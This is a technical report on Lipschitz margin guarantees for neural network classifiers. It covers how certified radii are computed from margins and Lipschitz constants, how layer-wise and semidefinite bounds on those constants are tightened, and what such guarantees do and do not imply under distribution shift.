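# Lipschitz Margin Guarantees for Classifiers under Distribution Shift

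## What the guarantee claims and the ideas it rests on

A Lipschitz margin guarantee is a proof that a classifier gives the same answer everywhere within a certain distance of a particular example. The proof needs two numbers: how far the classifier's score for its answer exceeds its score for any other answer at that example, and how quickly that lead can shrink as the input moves away. Much of the work on such proofs grew out of concern about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a classifier get them wrong. But the proof covers any input close enough to the example, whether or not an attacker produced it, so it may also help when a classifier is used on data unlike the data it learned from.

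Suppose a classifier gives each photograph a cat score and a dog score and picks the higher. One training photograph, which a person labelled "cat", scores 7 for cat and 1 for dog, a gap of 6. Suppose also that someone has proved that this gap can change by at most 2 for every unit of distance between two photographs. A test photograph 2 units away then has a gap of at least 6 − 2 × 2 = 2, so the classifier must call it a cat, and this is known without running the classifier on it. The lower limit on the gap falls to 0 at 3 units and −2 at 4 units, so the guarantee only covers photographs less than 3 units away. The classifier may still answer "cat" at 3 units or more, but the proof doesn't ensure it.

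The guarantee extends outwards from a labelled training photograph, called the *anchor*. The calculation does not use what the test photograph actually shows, so the result would be the same if it were a picture of a small dog.

### Scores, features and distances

A neural network classifier has two parts. The *feature map*, phi(x), turns an input x into a vector of features. The *head*, which in many networks is a single linear layer, turns those features into one *score* per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. The *margin* of a class is its score minus the highest score among the other classes, so a class with a positive margin is the prediction. Many classifiers then convert the scores into probabilities with a softmax function. Softmax keeps the scores in order and so does not change the prediction, which means the guarantee needs only the part of the network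 before it, as Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama note in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018).

A guaranteed distance means little unless its norm is known. The Euclidean norm of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and the maximum norm is its largest entry in absolute value. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image consists of 3,072 numbers. Changing every number by 0.01 moves the image 0.01 in the maximum norm but about 0.55 in the Euclidean norm. Changing only one number by 0.55 moves it about the same Euclidean distance but 55 times as far in the maximum norm. Distances in this report are Euclidean unless another norm is given.

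One can measure distance between inputs or between feature vectors. Feature vectors seem useful when the data shift, because two photographs of one cat in different light differ in almost every pixel but may still have similar features. However, the distances then depend on the feature map. Khosravani (2026), in *Selective Prediction from Agreement*, extends guarantees from a few labelled points to a large unlabelled pool in feature space, and points out that any change to the feature map requires recomputing the features and the constants.

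### The Lipschitz constant

The limit on how fast the gap can fall is a *Lipschitz constant*. For a function g it is the smallest number L such that

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′. The German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz wrote down a more general form of this condition in 1864, in a study of Fourier series.

The constant is *global* if it covers all pairs of inputs and *local* if it covers only pairs within a stated region, such as a ball around one example. The function x² has no finite global constant because its slope grows without bound, but its local constant between −1 and 1 is 2. For a smooth function with a single output, the constant over a convex region equals the length of the steepest gradient there (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*).

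A margin is almost no evidence of stability without a Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with known Lipschitz constants, compares two classifiers on one image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, has a margin of 10.2 on the image, but changing the image by a distance of about 0.07 reduces that margin to zero. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a margin of only about a third, yet its answer is guaranteed to stay the same for any change up to a distance of about 0.24.

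Checking every pair of inputs is impossible, so the usual way to bound a network's Lipschitz constant is to bound the constant of each layer and multiply the bounds. If the feature map stretches distances by at most a factor of A, and the head by at most a factor of B, then moving the input by a distance d moves the features by at most A × d and the scores by at most A × B × d.

The same reasoning turns a guarantee about features into one about inputs. If the decision holds within a distance ε in feature space and the feature map has Lipschitz constant L, then the decision holds within ε/L in input space. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) uses this step. A smaller L does not automatically strengthen the guarantee, because it also pulls the features of different classes closer together. For example, halving every feature halves both L and ε, which leaves ε/L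 unchanged.

For a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix W, the Euclidean Lipschitz constant is the *spectral norm* of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector. This equals the largest singular value of W. The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has constant 1, so it doesn't change the product of the layers' constants. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) calculated bounds for AlexNet, an image classifier with eight weighted layers. The bounds for individual layers range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000, excluding the network's normalisation layers. With that constant, even a margin of 10 guarantees an unchanged prediction only within a distance of about one hundred-thousandth.

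That product is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant and can be far larger. Suppose one layer stretches a picture threefold horizontally and squeezes it to a third vertically, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 3, so the product is 9, but together they leave every picture unchanged, so their true constant is 1. The product can grow exponentially with depth while the network's slope around a given input stays modest. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives this as a reason to work with local constants.

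The Lipschitz bound applies to the classifier's scores. The decision itself, "cat" or "dog", has no Lipschitz constant. Two photographs on opposite sides of the boundary between the classes get different answers however close together they are, so no finite L can limit the change in the answer per unit of distance. Any classifier that gives more than one answer is discontinuous somewhere. A "Lipschitz classifier" is one whose score function is Lipschitz, and the guarantee works by keeping the scores away from the point where the decision changes.

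### Distribution shift

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the distribution of a classifier's training data and that of the data it receives in use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a car designed for American roads and then imported into Britain, where the vehicles, weather and road layouts are different.

*Covariate shift* is the narrower case in which the inputs change but the probability of each label given an input does not. The same paper's example is a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Dark images become far more common, but the probability that a given dark image shows a pedestrian stays the same. In symbols, the training distribution P(x) P(y | x) becomes Q(x) P(y | x).

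Unlabelled data cannot show whether a real shift has this form. When a hospital revises its treatment protocols, the patients who arrive may be just like last year's but have different outcomes, and the admission records alone would not reveal the change. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) uses this case to illustrate the opposite of covariate shift, and describes shifts that mix several kinds of change as the most realistic.

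### Stable, correct, accurate

Under a Lipschitz margin guarantee, the prediction cannot change near a given point. Concluding that the prediction is correct at that point requires an additional premise, and concluding that the classifier works on the new data requires another.

Stability requires the least. It needs a margin at the point, a distance, and a *sound* bound on the Lipschitz constant, meaning a computed value that is certain to be at least as large as the true one. Dividing the margin by the right constant gives the distance. Stability doesn't depend on the label, so, as Brau and colleagues stress, if the model is confidently wrong at an input, the guarantee only ensures that it stays confidently wrong around that input.

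To conclude that the prediction at a covered test point is correct, we need the anchor's prediction to be correct and the test point to have the same true label as the anchor. No property of the network can ensure this second condition, called *label agreement*. In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) looked for the smallest change to a handwritten 1 that would flip each of several classifiers. For one of their most robust models, the change had a Euclidean size of 3.5, and the resulting image was on the border between a 1 and an 8, so they judged the new prediction correct. A guarantee that the model would still predict 1 well past 3.5 in that direction would have guaranteed a wrong prediction.

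The Lipschitz condition guarantees a distance only between points that the head already separates. If a head with constant L scores one point at least m above its decision threshold and an oppositely labelled point at least m below it, the two scores differ by at least 2m, so the points must lie at least 2m/L apart. If a dog photograph lies right beside a cat anchor, the head can get the dog wrong without violating this inequality. *CANDOR* (2026), which applies the inequality to medical images, states explicitly that the inequality limits the margin and not correctness. Khosravani makes the same distinction. The method there outputs a label only when every head consistent with the labelled points and the Lipschitz limits would give that label, and this agreement implies a correct answer only under further assumptions, such as well-separated classes in feature space.

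Accuracy on a new distribution is an average, so guaranteeing it also requires knowing where the new data fall. One method is to find the share of test points that lie within reach of an anchor (the *coverage*), then establish how many of those have their anchor's label. Another is to limit how far the whole distribution has moved, usually measured by the *Wasserstein distance*, the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other.

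*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) assumes covariate shift, with a Wasserstein distance of at most ρ between the old and new inputs. It also assumes that the loss (the penalty for a bad prediction) changes by at most L₁ per unit change in the scores, and that L₂ is a sound upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. It concludes that the average loss on the new data exceeds the average loss on the old data by at most ρ × L₁ × L₂.

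These premises are not enough. Consider a classifier that labels every photograph "cat". Its scores are constant, so L₂ is zero. It makes no errors on a collection of cats and gets every photograph wrong on a collection of dogs. Every photograph keeps its label, so covariate shift holds, yet the inequality gives a loss of zero on the dogs. The proof goes wrong by comparing the loss at two different inputs while using the first input's label probabilities for both. The missing premise is that the true label probabilities also change only gradually between neighbouring inputs, which is a softer form of label agreement.

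### Where the ideas come from

The link between Lipschitz functions and margins predates the deep learning boom. *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions* (von Luxburg and Bousquet, 2004) extends the support vector machine, which places a flat boundary as far as possible from the training points of both classes, to data that have distances but no natural coordinates, such as strings compared by edit distance. The classifier is the sign of a function f, chosen to have the smallest Lipschitz constant L among all functions with f ≥ 1 on one class and f ≤ −1 on the other. Since f is zero at any boundary point s, |f(x) − f(s)| is at least 1 for every training point x. It is also at most L times the distance from x to s, so every training point lies at least 1/L from the boundary. This generalizes the cat-and-dog arithmetic.

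With no further restriction on f, the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training point, is a solution. Let D be the smallest distance between two training points of opposite class. Any admissible f must change by at least 2 over that distance, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 2/D. The function (d₋(x) − d₊(x))/D, where d₋(x) and d₊(x) are the distances from x to the nearest negative and positive training points, meets the constraints with a constant of exactly 2/D. Its sign gives the nearest-neighbour label.

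*Efficient Classification for Metric Data* (Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer, 2018), the full version of a 2010 conference paper, filled two gaps in that framework. It gave fast algorithms that search for approximate rather than exact nearest neighbours, and it bounded the error rate directly, where the 2004 paper had bounded a stand-in for it. Its bounds assume that training and test examples come from the same distribution, so they give no guarantee under shift.

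In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found a nearly invisible change that produced a wrong answer for every neural network they studied and every sample they tried. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel brought accuracy to zero, while random noise some sixteen times larger left about half of the digits correctly classified. This matters for distribution shift because a Lipschitz guarantee has to hold in the worst direction, and most natural changes do not point that way. Szegedy and colleagues tried to explain the fragility by bounding the Lipschitz constant of each layer. They noted that small bounds rule out adversarial examples, but large bounds do not show that such examples exist.

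Hein and Andriushchenko turned this into a guarantee for individual inputs in 2017, the first of its kind by their account. They bounded the slope of the difference between two class scores, and only in a ball around the input. They reasoned that an ideal classifier is nearly flat inside each class and steep at the borders, so a global constant reflects the borders even for inputs far from any of them. On networks with a single hidden layer, their local guarantees were always larger than the global ones, by a factor of about 1.4 for an unregularised network on MNIST and nearly 8 for one on CIFAR-10 trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. They concluded that global constants would be too coarse to be useful for deep networks. This has held up fairly well for networks whose training doesn't constrain the constant. Later researchers got around the problem by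 building networks out of layers with a constant of 1. For these networks, the global constant now provides what Brau and colleagues describe as the guarantee that takes the least computation, a single run of the network.

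## Computing the distance within which a decision cannot change

The cat-and-dog example started from a proof that the gap between two scores changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. For a neural network, we usually start with a Lipschitz constant L for the whole vector of scores, then use it to bound how fast the gap between any two scores can change. There are several ways to do this, and they can give quite different distances for the same network and training example.

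This section uses one small example throughout. A linear head has two classes, with weight vectors (2, 0) and (0, 1). A training example of class 1 has the features (2, 0.5), so its scores are 2 × 2 = 4 for class 1 and 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for class 2. The head correctly predicts class 1, with a margin of 3.5.

### From one constant to a radius

Suppose the input moves by a distance d, the winning score changes by a, and the score of some rival class changes by b. The gap between the two scores then changes by a − b. The Lipschitz condition limits the length of the whole vector of changes, so it also limits these two entries:

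a² + b² ≤ (L × d)²

The gap shrinks most when the winner falls by L × d/√2 and the rival rises by the same amount, because (a − b)² can never exceed 2(a² + b²). The total loss is then √2 × L × d. So no rival can catch up with the winner as long as

d < margin / (√2 × L)

The right-hand side is the certified radius. At exactly that distance the two scores may tie, so the guarantee covers only points strictly closer.

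The argument applies to each rival class separately, so it still holds if moving the input changes which class is the runner-up. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* covers this case with a short lemma showing that the highest rival score cannot change by more than the largest change in any one rival's score.

For the head in the example, L is the spectral norm of the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), which is 2. The radius is 3.5/(1.414 × 2) = 1.24. This is a distance between feature vectors, because the calculation has only used the head so far.

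Kesidis, Miller and Xiang (2019), in *Notes on Margin Training and Margin p-Values for Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, use a different constant, L∞, which is the most that any single score can change per unit of Euclidean distance. Within a distance of margin/(2 × L∞), every score changes by less than half the margin, so the top score stays above the midpoint between the original top two scores and all the others stay below it. L∞ is never larger than L, but its formula has a factor of 2 instead of √2, so either formula can give the larger radius. In the example, both constants are 2, and the L∞ formula gives the smaller radius, 0.88. But if a head has ten classes whose weight vectors all have length 1 and point in almost the same direction, L∞ is 1 and L is about 3.16. The L∞ formula then gives the larger radius, because it divides the margin by 2 instead of about 4.5.

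### Other norms

The l_p norm of a vector raises the size of each entry to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. Euclidean distance is the case p = 2, and the maximum norm is the limit as p grows. The general certified radius is

margin / (2^(1/q) × L), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

and where L now measures changes in both the input and the scores in the l_p norm. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, proves this with Hölder's inequality, which says that the dot product of two vectors is at most the l_p norm of one times the l_q norm of the other. The gap between two scores is the dot product of the score vector with a vector that has 1 in the winner's place, −1 in the rival's place and zeros elsewhere. The l_q norm of that vector is 2^(1/q). This gives √2 for Euclidean distance, 2 for the maximum norm, and 1 for the l_1 norm, which adds up the sizes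 of all the changes.

In the example, L happens to be 2 in all three norms. The radius is 0.88 in the maximum norm, so changing each of the two features by less than 0.88 cannot alter the decision. In the l_1 norm, the radius is 1.75.

A Euclidean radius also implies a radius in the maximum norm, smaller by a factor of √n for an input of n numbers. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku et al.) reports a median certified Euclidean radius of 1.02 for a network on images of 28 by 28 pixels, which is only 0.036 in the maximum norm. The paper notes that an earlier method designed for the maximum norm certified a radius of 0.1 for over 94% of examples on the same network, but required far more computation.

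### Using the difference between two weight vectors

The formula with √2 allows for the worst head that has the given L. When the head is linear we know its weights, so we can do better. The gap between class c and class j is the dot product of the features with w_c − w_j, plus a constant if the head has bias terms. It therefore changes by at most ‖w_c − w_j‖ per unit of distance in feature space. The pairwise radius is the smallest value, over all rivals j, of

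(score of c − score of j) / ‖w_c − w_j‖

In the example, w_1 − w_2 is (2, −1), which has length √5 ≈ 2.236, so the radius is 3.5/√5 ≈ 1.57. The radius cannot be larger, because the point (0.6, 1.2) is at exactly that distance from (2, 0.5) and both of its scores are 1.2.

The generic radius of 1.24 is smaller because the √2 formula allows for a feature change that is stretched by the full factor of 2 and also split evenly between the scores. This head cannot produce that combination, because it stretches by 2 only when the first feature changes, and that affects only the score of class 1.

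The class with the second-highest score is not always the nearest one. Adding a third class with weights (1.9, 0) to the head gives that class a score of 3.8 and reduces the margin to 0.2. The gap between class 3 and the top class can shrink by at most 0.1 per unit of distance, so their scores can't be equal until a distance of 2. Class 2 can still match the top score at 1.57, so the correct pairwise radius remains 1.57. But the generic formula divides the new margin of 0.2 by √2 times the new spectral norm of 2.76 and gives 0.05. The formula may therefore greatly understate the radius for heads with several very similar classes, such as breeds of dog.

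The generic radius can also shrink after a change that affects no decision. Adding the vector (0, 10) to both weight vectors in the original example changes both scores by the same amount at every point, so every gap and every prediction stays the same. But it raises the spectral norm from 2 to about 14.9, and the generic radius drops to 0.17. The pairwise radius doesn't change. Hein and Andriushchenko's training penalty has the same property, because it depends only on differences between the slopes of the scores.

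*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) extends the pairwise idea to any network by bounding the Lipschitz constant of each score difference. The paper's simpler version gives each class its own constant and adds the constants of the two classes. In the example these are 2 and 1, so the gap shrinks by at most 3 per unit and the radius is 1.17. The sum is larger than necessary here because the direction in which class 1's score falls fastest is at right angles to the direction in which class 2's score rises fastest, and the features can't move fully in both at once. The pairwise constant never exceeds this sum or √2 × L.

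### From features back to the input

All the radii so far are distances between feature vectors. Suppose the feature map has a Lipschitz constant of 4. Dividing a feature-space radius by this constant gives the input-space radius, so the pairwise radius of 1.57 becomes 1.57/4 ≈ 0.39. The table gives both radii for each way of bounding the gap in the example.

| Limit on how fast the gap shrinks | Value per unit of feature distance | Radius in features | Radius in the input |
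|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the largest change in any single score | 4 | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Sum of the two classes' constants | 3 | 1.17 | 0.29 |
| √2 times the constant of the score vector | 2.83 | 1.24 | 0.31 |
| Length of the weight difference | 2.24 | 1.57 | 0.39 |

The feature-space radius always covers at least as many inputs as the input-space radius. Any input within 0.39 of the training example has features within 1.57, but an input at a distance of 5 may also have features within 1.57 if the feature map is insensitive to the difference between the two inputs. Checking this requires running the feature map on the new input. The difference between the radii matters when deciding which test points a set of training examples covers.

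### Why the scale of the scores does not matter

Multiplying all the scores by 10 turns a margin of 3.5 into 35 and also makes every Lipschitz constant ten times as large, so the radius stays the same. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, use this to show that networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can classify as well as ordinary networks, contrary to a common belief. Any ordinary network has a finite constant L, even if its value is unknown. Dividing its scores by L gives a network with constant 1 that makes the same predictions and is equally easy to fool. They demonstrated this by training a network with a constant of at most 1 to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, after replacing the labels with random ones.

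Neither a Lipschitz constant of 1 nor a large margin is evidence of robustness on its own, because the radius depends on the ratio of the margin to the constant. Distances in feature space also depend on the scale of the features, so a radius of 1.57 in one network's features may cover less than a radius of 0.5 in another's.

### Using slopes near the point

The feature map in the example may stretch distances by 4 in some places and by much less around the training example. Hein and Andriushchenko's formula takes advantage of this. It applies to networks whose scores have continuous slopes. For a ball of radius R around the input x, let S_j(R) be the greatest length that the difference between the gradients of score c and score j reaches anywhere in the ball. The radius is then the largest value, over all choices of R, of

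the smaller of R and the minimum over j of (score of c − score of j) / S_j(R)

As the input moves in a straight line away from x, the gap to class j can shrink by at most S_j(R) per unit of distance. This bound holds only inside the ball of radius R, so the guaranteed distance cannot exceed R. A larger ball raises that limit but may include points where the gap shrinks faster, so Hein and Andriushchenko use binary search to find the R that gives the largest guaranteed distance. For distances in an l_p norm, they measure the gradients in the l_q norm.

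Suppose that the feature map in the example stretches distances by a factor of at most 1 within 0.8 of the input, and by up to 4 beyond that. Inside this ball the gap shrinks by at most 2.236 per unit of distance. That rate would give a radius of 1.57, but it is guaranteed only up to 0.8, so the local radius is 0.8, about twice the global one. Using a larger ball would bring back the factor of 4 and reduce the radius to 0.39. Combining the two rates gives a better bound. At a distance of 0.8 the gap is still at least 1.71, and beyond that it shrinks by at most 8.94 per unit, so the decision holds for another 0.19, up to a distance of 0.99.

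The distance to the boundary can be estimated from the gradients at x alone, without considering the rest of the ball, by dividing the gap between two outputs by the length of the difference between their gradients. This estimate can't serve as a certificate because it can be far too large. If the gap stays at 3.5 for the first 0.2 units from x and then falls at 8.94 per unit, its gradient at x is zero and the estimate is infinite, but the boundary may be only 0.59 away. The estimate can still be useful for steering training. *FaiR-N* (2020), a paper on training networks to be fair and robust, describes it but uses an approximation that takes less computation, because training with the estimate itself would require second derivatives.

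Bounding the slope over a ball can also give a loose guarantee. Hein and Andriushchenko tested their formula on MNIST digits with kernel classifiers, which score an input by its similarity to the training points. The average guaranteed radius was between 0.037 and 0.058, while the smallest changes they could find that flipped the prediction averaged between 1.91 and 3.12. They attribute the gap to bounding a large sum term by term. The guarantee also did not rank the classifiers correctly, since the one that took the largest changes to fool had a smaller average guaranteed radius than the one that took the smallest.

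### When the radius equals the true distance

For a linear head, the pairwise radius is the exact distance to the decision boundary in feature space. The input-space radius of 0.39 is exact only if the feature map stretches distances by a factor of 4 everywhere along some path that leads to the point (0.6, 1.2). Otherwise the true distance is larger.

Some nonlinear classifiers also have exact radii. In a two-class problem, define a point's signed distance as its distance to the nearest point that gets the other prediction, positive for one class and negative for the other. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) proves that this function has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Take two points a distance d apart. If they get the same prediction, a path from either point to the boundary can go through the other point and then follow that point's shortest path, so their distances to the boundary differ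 by at most d. If they get different predictions, the straight line between them crosses the boundary and is split there into two pieces, each at least as long as the distance from its end to the boundary. The two signed distances therefore differ by at most d.

A classifier whose score is its signed distance to the decision boundary therefore has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and its certified radius is the absolute value of the score, which is the true distance by definition. There is no factor of √2 because the single signed score is already the gap. Dividing the example head's gap by √5 turns it into such a classifier. At (2, 0.5) the score is then 1.57, and moving that distance in the direction of steepest descent leads to (0.6, 1.2), which is on the decision boundary.

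Every two-class classifier has a signed distance function, so radii are too small because it is difficult to find a network that computes this function, not because of the formula. Béthune and colleagues show that the signed distance to the most accurate possible boundary gives the largest certificates among all classifiers of that accuracy, but no one can write this function down because the best boundary is unknown. In *Robust-by-Design Classification via Unitary-Gradient Neural Networks*, Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023) propose an architecture that approximates a signed distance, with gradients of length 1. Brau and colleagues explain in their tutorial that wherever the slope is less than 1, the score grows more slowly than the distance, so the certificate is too small.

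For problems with only one class of data, *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) trains a network with Lipschitz constant 1 to separate the real data from artificial points that fill the rest of the input space, leaving a small gap between them. With a suitable loss, the optimal solution is the signed distance to the data.

Leino and colleagues use a similar function to argue that global constants can, in principle, certify as much as local ones. Suppose local constants certify a radius of ε around every point in some finite set. Then any two points in the set with different predictions are more than 2ε apart, since their certified balls cannot overlap. A new classifier can give every input the prediction of the nearest point in the set, and use the signed distance to the resulting boundary, divided by ε, as its score. This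 classifier agrees with the original on the whole set, and its global constant of 1/ε is enough to certify the same radius there. The argument only covers the points in the set. On other inputs the new classifier is a nearest-neighbour rule, which may be much less accurate than the original network, and Leino and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find such a function.

Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how much each step of the calculation shrinks the certified radius. They applied the pairwise formula to the network for images of 28 by 28 pixels and compared the certified radius with the smallest change that an attack called DeepFool needed to flip the prediction. After ordinary training, replacing the computed bound on the constant with an estimate of the true global constant made the radius 39.9 times as large. Using the local constant instead of the global one increased it by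 another factor of only 1.13. The attack distance was 1.82 times that radius, or about 82 times the original one. The split is approximate because they estimated the true constants from the largest gradients they could find, which can only underestimate them, but it suggests that most of the loss came from the bound on the constant. This may also help explain why Hein and Andriushchenko saw such large gains from local constants, since the global figures in their comparison came from multiplying layer bounds.

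Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a network to have large certified radii, and its three factors were 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15. Its median certified radius was 1.02, larger than the median change with which the attack fooled the ordinary network, 0.97.

A radius can also be smaller than necessary because the nearest point on the boundary isn't a valid input. Pixel values are bounded, and the closest point that would change the decision may need a value outside those bounds. Hein and Andriushchenko point out that one can restrict the search for steep slopes to valid images, which can only increase the radius.

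### Certified robust accuracy

To describe a whole classifier rather than one point, researchers usually choose a distance ε and report the *certified robust accuracy*, which is the share of test points that the classifier gets right and whose certified radius is at least ε. In *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, Li, Haque and colleagues (2019) measure the margin of the true class, set it to zero if the prediction is wrong, and count the points whose margin is greater than √2 × L × ε.

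Suppose a classifier labels eight of ten test photographs correctly, and five of those eight have a certified radius of at least 0.3. Its certified robust accuracy at 0.3 is 50%. If an attack can flip two of the eight with changes smaller than 0.3, the true robust accuracy is at most 60%. Computing it exactly would require the exact distance to the decision boundary for every photograph. A misclassified photograph does not count toward either accuracy, even if its radius is 2. Accuracies for different values of ε or different norms are not comparable.

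Leino and colleagues turn the count into ordinary accuracy by adding an output to the network. This output equals the highest score that any rival could reach relative to the winner after a change of size ε. In the running example with their summed constant of 3, the extra output for ε = 1 is 0.5 + 3 = 3.5, which is below the winning score of 4, so the point passes. For ε = 1.2 the extra output is 4.1, so the point fails. If the extra output counts as a class that is never correct, the enlarged network's accuracy is the original network's certified robust accuracy.

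Certified robust accuracy uses balls around test points, while a guarantee that carries over from the training data uses balls around anchors. A classifier can therefore have 90% certified robust accuracy on a test set even if no anchor is near the data it receives after a shift.

One could also report an average radius instead of choosing ε. Béthune and colleagues define a version for two classes that adds the radius of each correctly classified point and subtracts the radius of each misclassified one. They show that if one averages within each class and adds the two averages, the highest possible sum is the Wasserstein distance between the classes. However, the classifier that reaches this maximum may be inaccurate. Suppose all inputs lie on a line, with 60% of the dogs at 0, half of the cats at 1, the other 40% of the dogs at 10 and the other half of the cats at 11. A classifier could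 separate them perfectly, but the score that maximizes the sum rises steadily between 0 and 11, and any threshold on it misclassifies at least 20% of the animals if cats and dogs are equally common. Béthune and colleagues prove that for other distributions with no overlap between the classes, the error can be arbitrarily close to one half.

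## Bounding the Lipschitz constant of a network that already exists

Every radius so far has assumed a known Lipschitz constant. For an ordinary trained network the constant is unknown, so we have to compute an upper bound from the weights. An overestimate only makes the certified radius smaller than it could be, but an underestimate makes it too large, and the guarantee may then be false. Methods range from arithmetic that takes a few seconds to searches whose running time can grow exponentially with network size.

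### Multiplying the layers' constants

The method that takes the least compute multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the layers. Suppose every layer has a spectral norm of 2 and is followed by a ReLU. Ten such layers give a bound of 1,024, so a margin of 10 certifies a Euclidean distance of only 10/(1.414 × 1,024) ≈ 0.007. Fifty layers give a bound of about 10¹⁵. Even with spectral norms of 1.1, fifty layers give a bound of 117.

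A convolution is a linear layer too, but its matrix is usually too large to write out. A layer that turns 64 feature maps of 112 by 112 pixels into 64 maps of the same size has about 800,000 inputs and 800,000 outputs, so its matrix M has about 640 billion entries. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) uses the power method to find the spectral norm without building M. The method starts with a random input v, replaces it with MᵀMv, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. A deep learning library can calculate MᵀMv directly, because it is the gradient of half the squared length of the layer's output once the bias is removed. As v turns towards the direction that M stretches most, the length of Mv approaches the spectral norm from below. Stopping early can therefore give an underestimate, which can make a certificate unsound.

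Each block of a residual network adds its input to the output of a branch g, so it computes x + g(x). Luo and colleagues give the rule for sums, under which the block's constant is at most 1 plus the constant of g. If every branch has a constant of 1, each block doubles the bound, and the sixteen blocks of the image classifier ResNet-50 multiply it by 65,536. The rule allows for the worst case, in which changes in g(x) point in the same direction as changes in x. If g(x) = −x/2, the block halves every distance, but the rule gives a bound of 1.5. When a network concatenates two outputs with constants A and B, the Euclidean constant of the result is at most √(A² + B²).

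Scaman and Virmaux turned such rules into an algorithm, AutoLip, which works on any function that a deep learning library can differentiate. AutoLip goes through the operations in order. For each one, it multiplies the operation's Lipschitz constant with respect to each input by the bound already found for that input, then adds the results. For AlexNet it gave an upper bound of 3.62 × 10⁷, about 46 times the figure that Szegedy and colleagues calculated in 2013 from different trained weights.

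The bound also depends on the constants of the activation functions. Researchers have often used 1 for the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, but Luo and colleagues prove that its constant is 1/4. Using 1 still gives a valid bound, but in a network with ten layers of sigmoids it makes the product about a million times larger than necessary.

### Why the product is too large

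The product is exact only if the direction in which each layer's output stretches most is also the direction to which the next layer is most sensitive. ReLU can do little to align these directions, since it only passes or blocks each coordinate. Scaman and Virmaux show that the best alignment ReLU can achieve between two random directions approaches 1/π as the dimension grows. If each layer had one dominant direction and these directions were unrelated, each activation layer would reduce the true constant by a factor of about three relative to the product. A network with five linear layers has four activation layers between them, so the product would be about 100 times too large. Real layers do not fit these assumptions exactly, so this is only a guide.

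A network with one input and two hidden neurons shows where tighter methods gain:

f(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x)

The ReLU returns x for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The incoming weights are (2, 1), with length √5, and the outgoing weights are (1, −1), with length √2. The product bound is therefore √5 × 1 × √2 = √10, or about 3.16.

Part of the excess comes from how the weights are scaled. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* that this rescaling can make the product bound of any ReLU network arbitrarily large. Rescaling can also lower the bound, by searching for the scaling that gives the smallest product. In the example, the best scaling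 gives incoming weights (√2, 1) and outgoing weights (√2, −1). Both have length √3, so the bound falls to 3.

### Semidefinite programs

A further improvement uses the fact that ReLU never falls and never rises faster than its input. Take two inputs that differ by d, and let a and b be the changes in the outputs of the two neurons. Then a lies between 0 and 2d and b lies between 0 and d, so both a(2d − a) and b(d − b) are at least zero. Adding twice the first expression and four times the second to the squared change in the network's output gives

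(a − b)² ≤ (a − b)² + 2a(2d − a) + 4b(d − b) = 4d² − (a + b − 2d)² − 2b² ≤ 4d²

The output therefore changes by at most 2 per unit of input. The product bound allows a and b to have opposite signs, which would make their difference large. In the new argument, we use their shared sign, which makes them partly cancel when subtracted.

Mahyar Fazlyab and colleagues automated this argument in 2019 with a method called LipSDP. It assigns one non-negative multiplier to each neuron (2 and 4 in the example) and requires that the leftover terms are never positive, which is the same as requiring that a certain matrix has no positive eigenvalues. The matrix entries depend linearly on the multipliers and on the squared Lipschitz bound, so finding the smallest bound is a semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem with reliable solvers. The 2019 version also allowed multipliers that link pairs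 of neurons, but other researchers found counterexamples to it. Ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin note in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) that keeping one multiplier per neuron avoids these counterexamples.

Computation time is the main obstacle. In the training method of ul Abdeen and colleagues, the semidefinite step takes time proportional to the cube of the number of neurons, so doubling the neurons makes it take eight times as long. A faster variant of LipSDP uses one multiplier per layer, but gives a looser bound.

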